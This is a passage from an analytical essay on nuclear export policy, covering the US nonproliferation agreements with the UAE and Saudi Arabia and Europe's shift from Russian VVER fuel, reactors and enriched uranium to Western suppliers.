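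Commercial weakness probably did contribute, though not in the way usually argued. A supplier short of work has more reason to bend the rules for a customer. Russia promised Iran a centrifuge plant in 1995, when the Russian nuclear industry was desperate for money, and set stricter conditions once Rosatom was selling well. The hope of orders for an idle American industry also helped motivate the exemption for India.

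*Durable institution under fire* argues instead that the NPT worked well while the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated, and later while the United States led alone. With several rival powers, enforcement needs the consent of more governments with different aims. The article cites the difficulty of getting Russian and Chinese support for sanctions on Iran, and disagreements over the 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018. This explanation fits the present trouble over Iran better than market share does, but it fits the India exemption less well, because the United States was still by far the strongest power when it pushed the exemption through.

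India applied to join the NSG in 2016 with American and Russian support, and Pakistan applied a week later. China has kept India out by insisting that new members belong to the NPT. Pakistan is also outside the treaty, but China continues to build reactors there.

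## Barakah and Saudi Arabia: American conditions on reactors built by others

A South Korean company built the four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast of the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates still accepted stricter nonproliferation terms from the United States than any earlier American partner had. In 2026, Saudi Arabia obtained much easier terms from an American government that hoped American companies would supply the reactors. The two agreements are a fairly direct test of whether a country has to build reactors to set conditions on them.

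### American terms, Korean reactors

In 2008, before it had chosen a vendor, the Emirati government set out a nuclear policy in which it promised to buy its fuel abroad and not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It had reason to worry about how the programme would look, because A. Q. Khan's network had moved centrifuge parts through Dubai, and in 2006 an outcry in Congress had led a Dubai company to sell the American port terminals it had just bought. The Emirates also relied on the United States for weapons and protection, so American approval mattered whoever built the plant.

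The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009 and a revised version that May. The revised agreement took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. Ten days later the Emirates gave the main contract, worth about $20 billion, to a group led by the Korean utility KEPCO. It beat a French group offering the EPR, largely on price, and a group led by General Electric and Hitachi. The American terms were already in force and did not depend on who won the contract.

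The Emirati 123 agreement (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009) goes much further than the usual consent rights. Article 7 bars the Emirates from enriching or reprocessing anything on their territory, wherever the uranium or the reactor comes from. If they break this promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back, though it must pay a fair price for them. The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American officials would license any exports.

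The agreement runs for 30 years, until 2039, but the ban in Article 7 continues for as long as any American items covered by the agreement remain in the country. Barakah should run for about 60 years, so the American parts inside it could keep the ban in force long after the agreement expires.

The Emirates had already renounced enrichment, so Washington achieved less than if it had changed a reluctant government's mind. But the agreement turned a voluntary policy into a binding obligation, which was useful in 2015, when the nuclear deal with Iran allowed Tehran to go on enriching. The Emirati ambassador in Washington reportedly told a senior congressman that his country no longer felt bound by its promise. The Emirates nevertheless stayed in the agreement and have built no enrichment plant.

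The United States also had some influence on safety. The first head of the new Emirati regulator, William Travers, had been the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The builders finished the first reactor in 2018, but the regulator did not issue an operating licence until February 2020, mainly because the operators were not ready. The fourth reactor entered commercial operation in 2024, twelve years after the first concrete was poured, although the UAE Embassy (2025) says the plant was fully online eight years after work began. The embassy says the plant now produces 40 terawatt-hours a year.

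### American technology in the Korean design

The APR1400 reactors at Barakah descend from a design by Combustion Engineering, an American company that agreed in 1987 to share its technology with South Korea. Westinghouse, which later took over Combustion Engineering's nuclear business, supplied coolant pumps and control equipment for Barakah. In 2012 the US Export-Import Bank agreed to lend the project $2 billion for American goods and services. The larger parts needed American export licences, which depended on the 123 agreement.

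American rules cover knowledge as well as hardware. Under the Part 810 regulation, a company needs authorisation from the US Energy Department to transfer American reactor technology abroad. The rule also applies when a foreign licensee passes that technology on to a third country. A general authorisation covers transfers to many allies, but the department decides case by case for other countries, including Saudi Arabia.

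In October 2022 Westinghouse tried to use this rule against its former partner, KEPCO. It sued KEPCO and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the APR1400 still contained Westinghouse technology and so could not be offered to the Czech Republic, Poland or Saudi Arabia without American permission. The Koreans replied that they had developed the design themselves. When KHNP tried to notify the Energy Department of its Czech bid, the department rejected the filing because only an American company could submit one, which in practice meant Westinghouse, a rival bidder for the same contract.

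The court dismissed the case in September 2023 because only the government can enforce the regulation. It never decided whose technology the reactor contained. The companies settled in January 2025. Korean newspapers later reported that for 50 years KHNP would give Westinghouse about $825 million in orders and licence fees for every reactor it exported, and would leave North America and most of Europe to Westinghouse.

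If these reports are right, Westinghouse, which went bankrupt in 2017 building its own reactors, could still collect fees from a successful competitor and restrict its business nearly forty years after the original licence. That is strong evidence that a supplier can keep control over reactor exports after it stops building reactors itself. But Westinghouse used this control for commercial purposes. None of the reported terms concerns safeguards or enrichment, and the American government got no new nonproliferation commitment from any buyer. The control may also weaken as Korean companies replace American parts and software, which Chinese companies did with the AP1000.

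### The gold standard

A State Department spokesman called the Emirati agreement the "gold standard" in 2010, and the term is still used for a binding promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol in it, which causes some confusion because nearly all American partners have accepted the protocol but very few have made that promise. Menton (2026) notes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that only two of the 26 agreements now in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the standard.

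Both of those partners depend on American protection and wanted the agreement more than they wanted enrichment. Few other countries are in that position. Japan and several European partners already had enrichment or reprocessing plants. Jordan, which has its own uranium, refused to give up its rights and agreed in 2015 to buy two Russian reactors, but dropped the project in 2018 because of its cost. South Korea kept asking for more freedom, and in 2015 it obtained a possible route to enrichment, subject to American approval. In November 2025 President Trump ended the long-standing American opposition to South Korea using that route.

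The Emirates had protected themselves against being the only country in the region to accept such terms. In his message to Congress, President Obama said the United States had confirmed that the Emirates' terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Egypt has had a similar assurance since 1981. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask for talks on changing theirs, but Article 14 requires both governments to agree to any amendment. Even so, an American president would find it awkward to refuse the Emirates something he had just given Saudi Arabia.

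### How the Saudi terms loosened

Saudi Arabia once seemed likely to follow the Emirates. In 2008 it made a preliminary arrangement with Washington in which it too agreed not to pursue sensitive technology, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. But in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran acquired a nuclear weapon, Saudi Arabia would too. By 2019 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, was saying that the kingdom wanted the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment.

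Talks on a 123 agreement took more than a decade, and the American position softened over that time. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey to require both the Additional Protocol and a renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. President Biden wanted Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, and nuclear cooperation was one of the Saudi conditions for doing so, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*. His administration was willing to discuss some form of enrichment. It still insisted on the protocol, according to *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Trump administration signed the agreement in July 2026 without either requirement, and Rubio, now secretary of state, defended it.

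| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned, whatever the origin of the uranium | Possible for material under the agreement, if both governments agree after a two-year study |
| Reprocessing at home | Banned | Not renounced; needs American consent for material under the agreement |
| American enrichment technology | The agreement forbids its transfer | The agreement does not authorise a transfer, but the two governments will discuss one |
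| Additional Protocol | Needed before any American export | Not needed; extra inspections at "covered sites" |
| Choice of vendor | Open | "Qualified suppliers", chiefly American |
| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

The documents Trump sent to Congress on 24 August leave open the question of enrichment, although he has said there will be none. According to the Arms Control Association's analysis of the documents, *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the joint study is to begin as soon as the agreement takes effect. Any plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a further study.

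Those limits are less reassuring than they look, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment there are 19, and at 20 per cent only 4. Reaching 5 per cent takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent, by the standard formula and assuming a typical amount of uranium-235 is left in the waste.

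The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States might build and run a "black box" enrichment plant that would keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, notes that the European company Urenco has a similar arrangement, in which even the operators of its plants have no access to the underlying technology. But Urenco has done this only in countries that already knew how to design centrifuges. The Saudi government could also seize the plant in a crisis. The only American-designed centrifuges now running are about forty times as powerful as the Iranian ones that most worry Washington, so even a fairly small number would matter.

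The newspaper also reported that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before it can enrich alone or with another partner. This term may be in one of two side letters the administration has classified. Squassoni thinks the American negotiators must be serious about enrichment, since they would hardly have needed special safeguards for it otherwise. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, sees no near-term reason for enrichment in a country with no reactors. The study may only postpone the argument over whether to allow it.

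### Inspections at covered sites

Saudi Arabia already accepts ordinary safeguards on all its nuclear material. The new arrangement adds further checks at sites where the country works with the United States. The IAEA can visit these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there, and can take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia must also describe the buildings and the equipment made there, and provide a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any cooperation begins.

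An Additional Protocol also lets inspectors follow up suspicions elsewhere in the country. Under the Saudi arrangement, if a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the two governments need only consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. The extra measures do not appear to cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does on its own. The arrangement would therefore be quite good at detecting Saudi misuse of an American-supplied plant, but much weaker at finding a secret plant like Iran's at Natanz.

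Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. His view deserves some weight, since his agency will carry out the inspections and will get more access than it has now. But he is comparing the terms with what Saudi Arabia currently allows. They are weaker than those most other American partners accept, which is the comparison critics make.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rule on enrichment exports, under which the recipient should have an Additional Protocol. A country that is still working toward one can use other suitable safeguards agreed with the IAEA, and the administration could try to argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies. That would be a strained reading, because Saudi Arabia has refused a protocol. The administration's public assessment does not discuss the NSG guidelines.

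### Congress in December 2026

Congress has 90 days in session to block the agreement. The count began on 14 September and, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), ends on 13 December. Markey and fellow Democratic senator Jeff Merkley have proposed a resolution of disapproval. On 4 December, ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) predicted a close Senate vote within days. But to block the agreement, both chambers would have to pass the resolution and then override a veto with two-thirds majorities.

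Some Republicans are also uneasy. Senator John Kennedy sees little sense in fighting one Middle Eastern country over its nuclear programme while encouraging another's. Several senators from both parties asked the administration to declassify the side letters, and it declined.

The agreement will probably survive the vote. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that it will take effect later in December. The two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters, and Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and the Saudis have long said they want a clear path to a Palestinian state before they join.

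Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a law attaching conditions to exports, as Congress did for the American agreement with China in the 1980s. Trump could veto that law too, but the prospect of conditions may discourage companies from spending much on a Saudi project.

### Would Russia or China have taken the sale?

Part of Rubio's defence of the agreement is that it keeps China and Russia out of the Saudi programme. Other supporters argue that the gold standard is a poor benchmark because hardly any country has met it. Menton accepts that point, and also that rival suppliers have historically asked for less. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* includes a more cautious argument from David Albright, a physicist who studies weapons programmes. He thinks an arrangement that gives the United States some control over Saudi enrichment may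 be better than one between Saudi Arabia and a partner such as Pakistan.

Henry Sokolski, who runs a nonproliferation research centre in Washington, and Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have argued against this kind of reasoning for years. They say a sale without nonproliferation conditions gives the supplier no influence over proliferation, so a supplier that drops its conditions to win an order can hardly justify the sale as a way to impose them.

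They are mostly right, though they leave out the pressure a supplier can apply later, as when American officials used a reactor loan to make South Korea cancel its French reprocessing plant. But Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil, gas and sunlight, so it could manage without one delayed reactor more easily than South Korea could.

The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* lists four approved bidders in Saudi Arabia as of July 2024: CNNC, EDF, KEPCO and Rosatom. Only CNNC and Rosatom are rivals of the kind Rubio has in mind, since EDF is not an American adversary and KEPCO could hardly have sold the APR1400 against Washington's wishes.

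Rosatom and CNNC could both have supplied a reactor, probably without asking for an Additional Protocol; Russia had not asked Egypt for one. But Rosatom's cheap loans matter less to Saudi Arabia, one of the few newcomer countries that can pay for a plant itself, and sanctions would complicate the payments. CNNC had exported power reactors only to Pakistan. Saudi Arabia had courted foreign vendors for more than a decade without signing a construction contract. In 2023 Saudi officials disclosed that they were considering a Chinese bid, and some admitted they hoped this would make the United States relax its terms.

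The case is much weaker for enrichment, the concession that matters most. Neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in supplying enrichment technology to customers, according to Menton. Both had cooperation agreements with Saudi Arabia for years and did not provide it. Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, so it has a commercial reason to discourage customers from building their own enrichment plants. Russia did promise Iran a centrifuge plant in 1995 but withdrew the promise under American pressure.

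If the United States had held firm, it might have lost the reactor order to Russia, and Saudi Arabia would have had a Russian plant, Russian fuel and no Additional Protocol. That would have been a commercial loss, but it would not obviously have brought the kingdom closer to a bomb than an American plant with a possible enrichment facility. If the reported ten-year wait is real and enforceable, the agreement's advocates can fairly reply that no Russian contract would have stopped Saudi Arabia from looking for centrifuges elsewhere.

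Pakistan is the more worrying alternative because it has centrifuges and signed a mutual defence pact with Saudi Arabia in 2025. A new American agreement cannot undo that relationship. Squassoni warns that an openly operating enrichment plant could even make it easier to hide secret work done with Pakistani or Chinese help.

The commercial gain is also uncertain. Squassoni estimates that a handful of reactors would bring in $40 billion to $60 billion, most likely for Westinghouse, which now belongs to the Canadian uranium company Cameco and the investment firm Brookfield. Saudi Arabia has agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company that both governments accept, and the United States has no obvious way to force the kingdom to place an order. The agreement with India raised similar hopes, but India has still not bought an American reactor. American companies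 could also lose some of the fuel sales that normally follow a reactor sale if Saudi Arabia enriches its own uranium.

The terms loosened for political as well as commercial reasons. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option of enrichment, which the Emirates had given up before they were required to, and two American presidents wanted the kingdom to recognise Israel. Still, the administration presents the agreement largely as a way to revive American reactor exports, and it put what the text calls an "unprecedented commercial provision" alongside the weakened safeguards. In 2009 Washington was content to let the Koreans build Barakah on American terms. It could have offered Saudi Arabia the same choice, since its leverage over Korean technology and its influence as the kingdom's protector did not depend on a Westinghouse sale.

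The Emirates may now ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia, a possibility that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* also raises. They need enrichment less than ever, with four reactors running on imported fuel, and in 2025 their embassy still presented the gold standard as a sign of good relations with Washington. But if they ask and Washington agrees, the United States will have weakened its strictest agreement in the Middle East for a reactor order it has not yet won.

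## Ukraine, Finland and Poland: replacing Russian fuel and reactors

Western companies are still only hoping for the Saudi order, but they have taken business from Rosatom in Europe since 2022. Westinghouse now makes fuel for Soviet-designed reactors, and four countries already use it. Poland has chosen an American design for its first nuclear plant, though the plant does not yet have a construction contract.

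### Why VVER fuel is hard to replace

Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets in long metal rods, which the manufacturer bundles into assemblies. Thin metal lattices called spacer grids hold the rods apart so that water can flow between them. Most Western assemblies are square, but VVER assemblies are hexagonal, so a Western manufacturer has to design new ones. It needs two designs, because the older VVER-440 takes a much smaller assembly than the VVER-1000. Some of the VVER-440's assemblies also move in and out of the core to control the reaction, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

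Matching the shape of the Russian fuel is probably easier than making new assemblies that work beside it. Operators replace only about a quarter of the core at each refuelling, according to a Ukrainian plant director in The Public's *Українські АЕС поетапно переходять на паливо Westinghouse*, so the new assemblies stand next to a competitor's for several years. If the new assemblies resist the flow of water more than the Russian ones, water goes around them and they run hotter. If they are weaker, the Russian ones can bend them. The designer therefore needs detailed data on the Russian fuel, which Westinghouse could not easily get. Westinghouse had supplied VVER fuel before, to Temelín in the Czech Republic, but that plant avoided the problem by starting with a full core of Westinghouse fuel.

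The national regulator also has to approve the fuel, which requires calculations showing that the rods will stay cool in normal running and in accidents, supported by measurements. Operators usually load a few test assemblies, leave them in the reactor for about four years and inspect them at each refuelling, and extra money does little to shorten this process.

### Ukraine's switch, 2000 to 2028

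Ukraine began looking for a second fuel supplier long before it was at war with Russia. In 2000 it signed an agreement with the United States to test American fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse signs VVER-440 fuel agreement with Ukraine*. Westinghouse began designing the fuel in 2001 with help from an American government laboratory, and six test assemblies went into a reactor at the South Ukraine plant in 2005. They were in good condition when they were removed in 2010. Westinghouse supplied 42 assemblies for the same reactor that year, and 42 for each of two reactors in 2011.

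During refuelling in 2012, workers found scratches on several Westinghouse assemblies and damage to some of the spacer grids. The fuel rods were intact, but Ukraine's regulator refused to let any more fuel of that design into the reactors.

Rosatom's *A fuel of contention* blames the American assemblies, which it says lost their shape. Abdullayev, Kulish and colleagues measured the fuel and found that the stiffer Russian assemblies around it caused most of the distortion (*Westinghouse Fuel Assemblies Performance after Operation in South-Ukraine NPP Mixed Core*, 2013). Both accounts can be right, because the Russian fuel probably bent the American fuel, but Westinghouse's first design failed to withstand that, as replacement fuel must.

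Ukraine ran only Soviet-designed reactors, and its regulator had stopped the use of an American fuel design from Westinghouse on safety grounds. Westinghouse then made the outer straps of the grids thicker and from a stronger alloy, and worked out a safer order for loading the core. The new design went into the reactor in March 2015 without damage.

By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, had extended its contract with Westinghouse to cover the Zaporizhzhia plant. In July 2018 one of the South Ukraine reactors became the first in the country to run on Westinghouse fuel alone (Westinghouse 2018). Westinghouse was then supplying fuel to six of Ukraine's 15 reactors.

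Energoatom stopped buying Russian fuel in early March 2022, days after the invasion. It could stop because it had fuel in stock and another supplier. The two reactors at Khmelnytskyi ran for about two more years on Russian fuel that Energoatom had bought before the war.

Replacing the fuel in the two VVER-440s at the Rivne plant was more difficult. Energoatom ordered it in September 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse VVER-440 fuel loaded into reactor*, but Westinghouse had not finished developing it. The company then did the design, licensing and manufacturing in parallel. One of its executives says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна до 2028р. повністю перейде на використання виключно палива Westinghouse* that the process took a year and a half. The first batch went into one of the reactors on 10 September 2023.

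That was fast, but Westinghouse already had experience with VVER-440 fuel. In 1998 the British company BNFL, which bought Westinghouse soon afterwards, supplied test assemblies to Finland's Loviisa plant. Seven batches of fuel followed between 2001 and 2007, before Westinghouse lost some tenders and left the market. Energoatom is therefore wrong to say that every VVER-440 reactor had previously used only Russian fuel.

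Ukraine's nuclear plants have all switched to buying American fuel, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Energoatom highlights Westinghouse fuel performance for VVER-440 reactors* (2026), but some cores still contain Russian assemblies. Westinghouse (2026) expects the nine reactors under Ukrainian control to run entirely on its fuel from 2028. That date is plausible because Khmelnytskyi received its first American fuel in 2024 and replaces about a quarter of a core at a time.

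Full replacement will have taken 28 years from the first agreement. But Ukraine was already much less exposed by 2022, because it had a tested alternative fuel for its VVER-1000s, which were 13 of its 15 reactors.

### The other European operators

The war led other countries to buy the Westinghouse fuel that Ukraine had spent two decades testing. Westinghouse now has fuel contracts with all the VVER operators in the European Union. It makes this fuel in Västerås, Sweden, so although the company is American, the fuel is largely a European product.

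| Country | Soviet-designed reactors in operation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 9, excluding occupied Zaporizhzhia | Westinghouse fuel in all nine; no Russian fuel from 2028 |
| Finland | 2 | Westinghouse fuel in one reactor, from a 2024 delivery |
| Bulgaria | 2 | Westinghouse fuel makes up half of one core; test assemblies planned for the other |
| Czech Republic | 6 | First Westinghouse batch in Temelín 1; licensing under way for Dukovany |
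| Slovakia | 5, with another starting up | Licensing under way; the newest reactor will start on Russian fuel |
| Hungary | 4 | Licensing under way; first Westinghouse delivery planned for 2028 |

The Czech nuclear plant at Temelín is returning to Westinghouse fuel. It started up on that fuel in 2000, had trouble with assemblies bending, and switched to Russian fuel in 2010. In November 2026 workers loaded 66 Westinghouse assemblies into the first reactor, whose core holds 163, and the rest are due to be replaced by 2029. World Nuclear News' *Temelín's first unit switching to Westinghouse fuel* (2026) reports that the Czech regulator gave permission in August after more than eight years of analysis and testing. Framatome is to supply fuel for the second reactor.

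Framatome has also taken a shorter route through its subsidiary Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which plans to make VVER fuel at Lingen, in north-western Germany, using Rosatom's technology. The environmental group BUND sued in September 2026, citing security risks and Russian influence, but on 5 October Lower Saxony allowed the project to go ahead while the case continued, according to Digges. The nuclear analyst Dmitry Gorchakov sees a gap between what European politicians say about Rosatom and what they permit. His criticism is fair. A factory in Germany would protect operators if Russia stopped shipping finished fuel, but it would still leave them doing business with Rosatom.

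Spare parts can be harder to replace than fuel. *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom* (Digges, 2026) reports that Bulgaria has again needed exemptions from EU sanctions to import Russian equipment that has no good substitute. In Armenia, where the EU pays for safety improvements at a Soviet-built plant, Moscow has complained about the Western contractors and warned that their work could jeopardise Rosatom's safety guarantees. The original vendor evidently still has some influence decades later, which in Armenia it is using against a safety upgrade.

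### Hanhikivi: cancelling before construction

Finland could get out of a Russian reactor contract fairly easily because nobody had started building the reactor. In 2013 the Finnish company Fennovoima chose a VVER-1200 for the Hanhikivi peninsula, on Finland's west coast, and Rosatom took about a third of Fennovoima's shares. The reactor was supposed to be running by 2024, but the start of construction slipped repeatedly, and the Finnish regulator was still waiting for adequate design documents years after the 2013 decision.

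Fennovoima ended the contract in May 2022, citing Russian delays and the added risks from the war. CSIS puts more weight on Finnish concerns about sovereignty and security. Both explanations are plausible, because the project was already in trouble before the invasion, and afterwards the Finnish government seems very unlikely to have licensed a plant partly owned by the Russian state.

No reactor has been built at Hanhikivi, and the two sides have claimed billions of euros from each other. Finland has rejected Rosatom as a builder but still runs its two Soviet VVER reactors at Loviisa.

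Hungary stayed with Rosatom. It got the EU to exempt its Paks II project from sanctions in June 2024, in return for dropping its opposition to restrictions on Russian liquefied gas. The Trump administration also exempted the project from American sanctions, according to OSW. Construction is now under way, but Bellona (2026) reports that Hungary's new government is considering replacing Rosatom as the main contractor. In October, *A lengyeleknél ilyen még nem volt* (Világgazdaság, 2026) described the future of the two reactors as undecided. Cancelling now would cost much more than it would have before construction, and another vendor could not simply put its own reactor on foundations designed for a VVER.

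### Poland chooses Westinghouse

Poland selected the AP1000 in November 2022 for three reactors at Lubiatowo-Kopalino, on the Baltic coast. EDF and South Korea's KHNP had also made offers. The Polish government openly valued its alliance with the United States, which was reinforcing its troops in Poland at the time. American protection helped to win the order, the reverse of the usual argument that reactor exports bring the supplier influence.

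Poland's plant should cost about $50 billion for 3,750 megawatts, or roughly $13,000 per kilowatt. Russia's original estimate for Akkuyu was about $4,000 per kilowatt. The figures come from different years and may not include the same things, but Poland is clearly paying a great deal to avoid Rosatom. Polish energy minister Miłosz Motyka says in UA.News' *Poland targets 2027 for $50bn nuclear plant contract* that Russia used energy as a weapon and that Poland does not intend to do business with it again.

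Western vendors cannot offer Russian-style loans, so the Polish state is paying much of the cost itself. *Europe Approves State Aid For Poland Nuclear Station* (Dalton, 2025) reports that the European Commission approved about 60 billion zloty ($16.5 billion) in public aid, a third of the estimated cost. In February 2026 the US Export-Import Bank agreed to finance some of the engineering and site work, which Westinghouse (2026) called a first step towards further loans. The Westinghouse statement quotes Dan Lipman, a company executive who previously argued for export support at the Nuclear Energy Institute.

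Westinghouse, its partner Bechtel and the Polish state company PEJ agreed the main terms of the EPC contract in September 2026 and hoped to finish negotiating by the end of the year (World Nuclear News, *Polish plant contract negotiations move to next stage*, 2026). They now expect to sign by the end of March 2027. Westinghouse has already placed conditional orders for modules with four Polish companies (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse places initial orders for Polish plant*, 2026). On 20 November the partners signed a letter of intent to order more of the equipment that takes longest to make.

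PEJ plans to pour the first concrete in late 2028 and allows about seven years for construction and one for testing, according to World Nuclear News' *Application lodged for Poland's first nuclear power plant*. That would finish the first reactor in late 2036, the year it is due, with almost no room for delay. The first Chinese AP1000s took more than nine years and the American ones at least ten. The design is now finished and several AP1000s have been running for years, which should help, but Polish companies have never built a power reactor, and some will be making safety-related modules for the first time.

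The plant will probably do more for Westinghouse than for American influence over nuclear rules. Poland already accepts full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, and it must follow EU nuclear safety law. PEJ also intends to buy fuel from several suppliers and keep a stock on site, so it will not depend on Westinghouse for fuel the way buyers of Russian reactors used to depend on Rosatom.

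### Russian uranium in Western reactors

Western countries also depend on Russia for enriched uranium, which every fuel manufacturer needs, including those that supply American and French reactors. Enriched uranium is interchangeable, so a buyer can change suppliers without years of testing, but only if another supplier has enough spare capacity. Russia has about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity.

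In 2024 Rosatom companies supplied about 15 per cent of the enriched uranium delivered to the EU and 20 per cent of American demand, according to OSW. Digges puts Russia's share of American imports in 2025 at 24 per cent, which is not necessarily an increase because it is a share of imports rather than demand. Urenco's European plants supplied 57 per cent of imports and up to 40 per cent of demand, which implies that imports met about 70 per cent of demand and Russia about 17 per cent. OSW, however, wrote that Russia's share had increased again in 2025, perhaps using figures for only part of the year.

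Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024. The ban took effect that August and lasts until 2040, but the government can grant waivers until the end of 2027 if buyers have no alternative. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its exports to the United States. OSW describes the Russian restriction as a dead letter, so the trade continues with both governments' permission. Britain has brought forward its phase-out of Russian nuclear fuel from 2030 to 2028.

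The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in Eunice, New Mexico, belongs to Urenco. In January 2026 the Department of Energy promised $2.7 billion to three other companies to expand enrichment over the next decade. Urenco is also enlarging the Eunice plant, but will not complete its latest expansion until 2036. Much of the new capacity will therefore arrive after the waivers end. Gorchakov expects the United States to stop using Russian uranium "primarily thanks to Urenco", whose American and European plants together meet about 70 per cent of American demand. The European governments that founded Urenco did not want to depend on the United States for enrichment, but the United States now depends largely on Urenco.

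### Zaporizhzhia and the limits of sanctions

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Specialists from Rosatom, the Russian state company that is the world's leading reactor exporter, arrived soon afterwards. That October Putin declared the plant Russian property, and Rosatom set up a company to run it.

All six reactors are shut down, but they still need electricity to cool the fuel. In June 2026 the plant depended on a single backup power line and had to switch to emergency diesel generators four times. Digges reports that IAEA inspectors still could not enter some important areas. Alexander Nikitin, a Bellona expert, thinks the damage will be so severe that whoever controls the plant after the war will not be able to run it without extensive reconstruction.

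The plant also contains American technology, because several of its reactors had been using Westinghouse fuel. In March 2023 the US Energy Department warned Rosatom that American law barred it from handling that technology. The warning had no visible effect at the plant, which the Russian army controlled.

By February 2026 only Ukraine had sanctioned Rosatom itself, according to CSIS. OSW attributes this mainly to Western dependence on Rosatom's fuel and enrichment. In 2022 the EU had 18 operating Soviet-designed reactors, and no licensed replacement for Russian fuel was ready for most of them. These reactors supplied about half of the electricity in Slovakia and Hungary. EU sanctions need unanimous agreement, so Hungary could block them on its own.

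Another reason was that Russia earned far less from enriched uranium, $2.7 billion in 2023, than from oil and gas. A ban would have cost Moscow relatively little while causing serious problems for some EU members, so even a less dependent government might have started with oil.

OSW points out that the Kremlin has also been careful not to use Rosatom as it used Gazprom, the state company that cut gas supplies to Europe from 2021. If Rosatom had stopped fuel deliveries, it would have lost the reputation for reliability that it needs to win new orders. European customers started looking for other suppliers anyway, so Russia is losing this market after gaining little from the threat to withhold fuel.

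The sanctions act that President Trump signed on 18 September 2026 shows how slowly the move away from Russian nuclear fuel is going. It threatens tariffs of up to 100 per cent on the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* (2026). But Outlook India's *US Threatens Russia's Oil Buyers, But Carves Out Nuclear Exceptions For Itself* (2026) explains that the act exempts civil nuclear cooperation with Russia and the uranium imports that existing law still permits. Sanctions on Rosatom's executives do not begin until January 2028, just after the import waivers end, and the president can set them aside on national security grounds. Earlier drafts would also have punished foreign buyers of Russian uranium.

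### Rosatom's prospects

Rosatom's foreign revenue fell to $16.5 billion in 2025 from more than $18 billion the year before, the first decline in several years. One year's decline does not establish a trend, since payments on large construction projects vary. Rosatom reports $200 billion of foreign orders, equal to about 12 years of foreign revenue at the 2025 rate. China bought record amounts of Russian enriched uranium in 2025, which made up for some lost Western business, but Bellona reports that China pays considerably less than Western customers.

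New reactor orders are the bigger uncertainty. Rosatom claims agreements for 17 further units, which Aris says would go to Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Myanmar, Kyrgyzstan and Ethiopia. Aris also reports talks with 15 more governments about roughly 50 units. Several of these countries could not pay for a large reactor without a Russian loan, and the Russian government has less money to lend than it did ten years ago. The talks show that Rosatom still has interested customers, but few of the projects are likely to start soon.

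OSW counts no binding Rosatom contract for a new foreign project since the invasion, while CSIS counts Uzbekistan's. Uzbekistan signed a contract in May 2024 for small reactors only, and in September 2025 the two sides changed the project to two large reactors and two small ones. The terms of the new version were still unsettled when OSW made its count, with a detailed contract due in March 2026. Construction has since begun, so Uzbekistan now counts as a new customer, but one in more than four years is a poor result for a company with Rosatom's share of the market.

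Ukraine has shown that a country can change its fuel supplier, at least if it owns its reactors and has a capable regulator. This contradicts Aris's description of a reactor as a 60-year fuel contract with a supplier that the buyer cannot change. Later buyers can use fuel designs that already exist. Bangladesh could in principle order VVER fuel elsewhere one day, though it would still owe Russia for the plant, and nobody has yet licensed a Western assembly for the VVER-1200.

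### What the Western recovery has built

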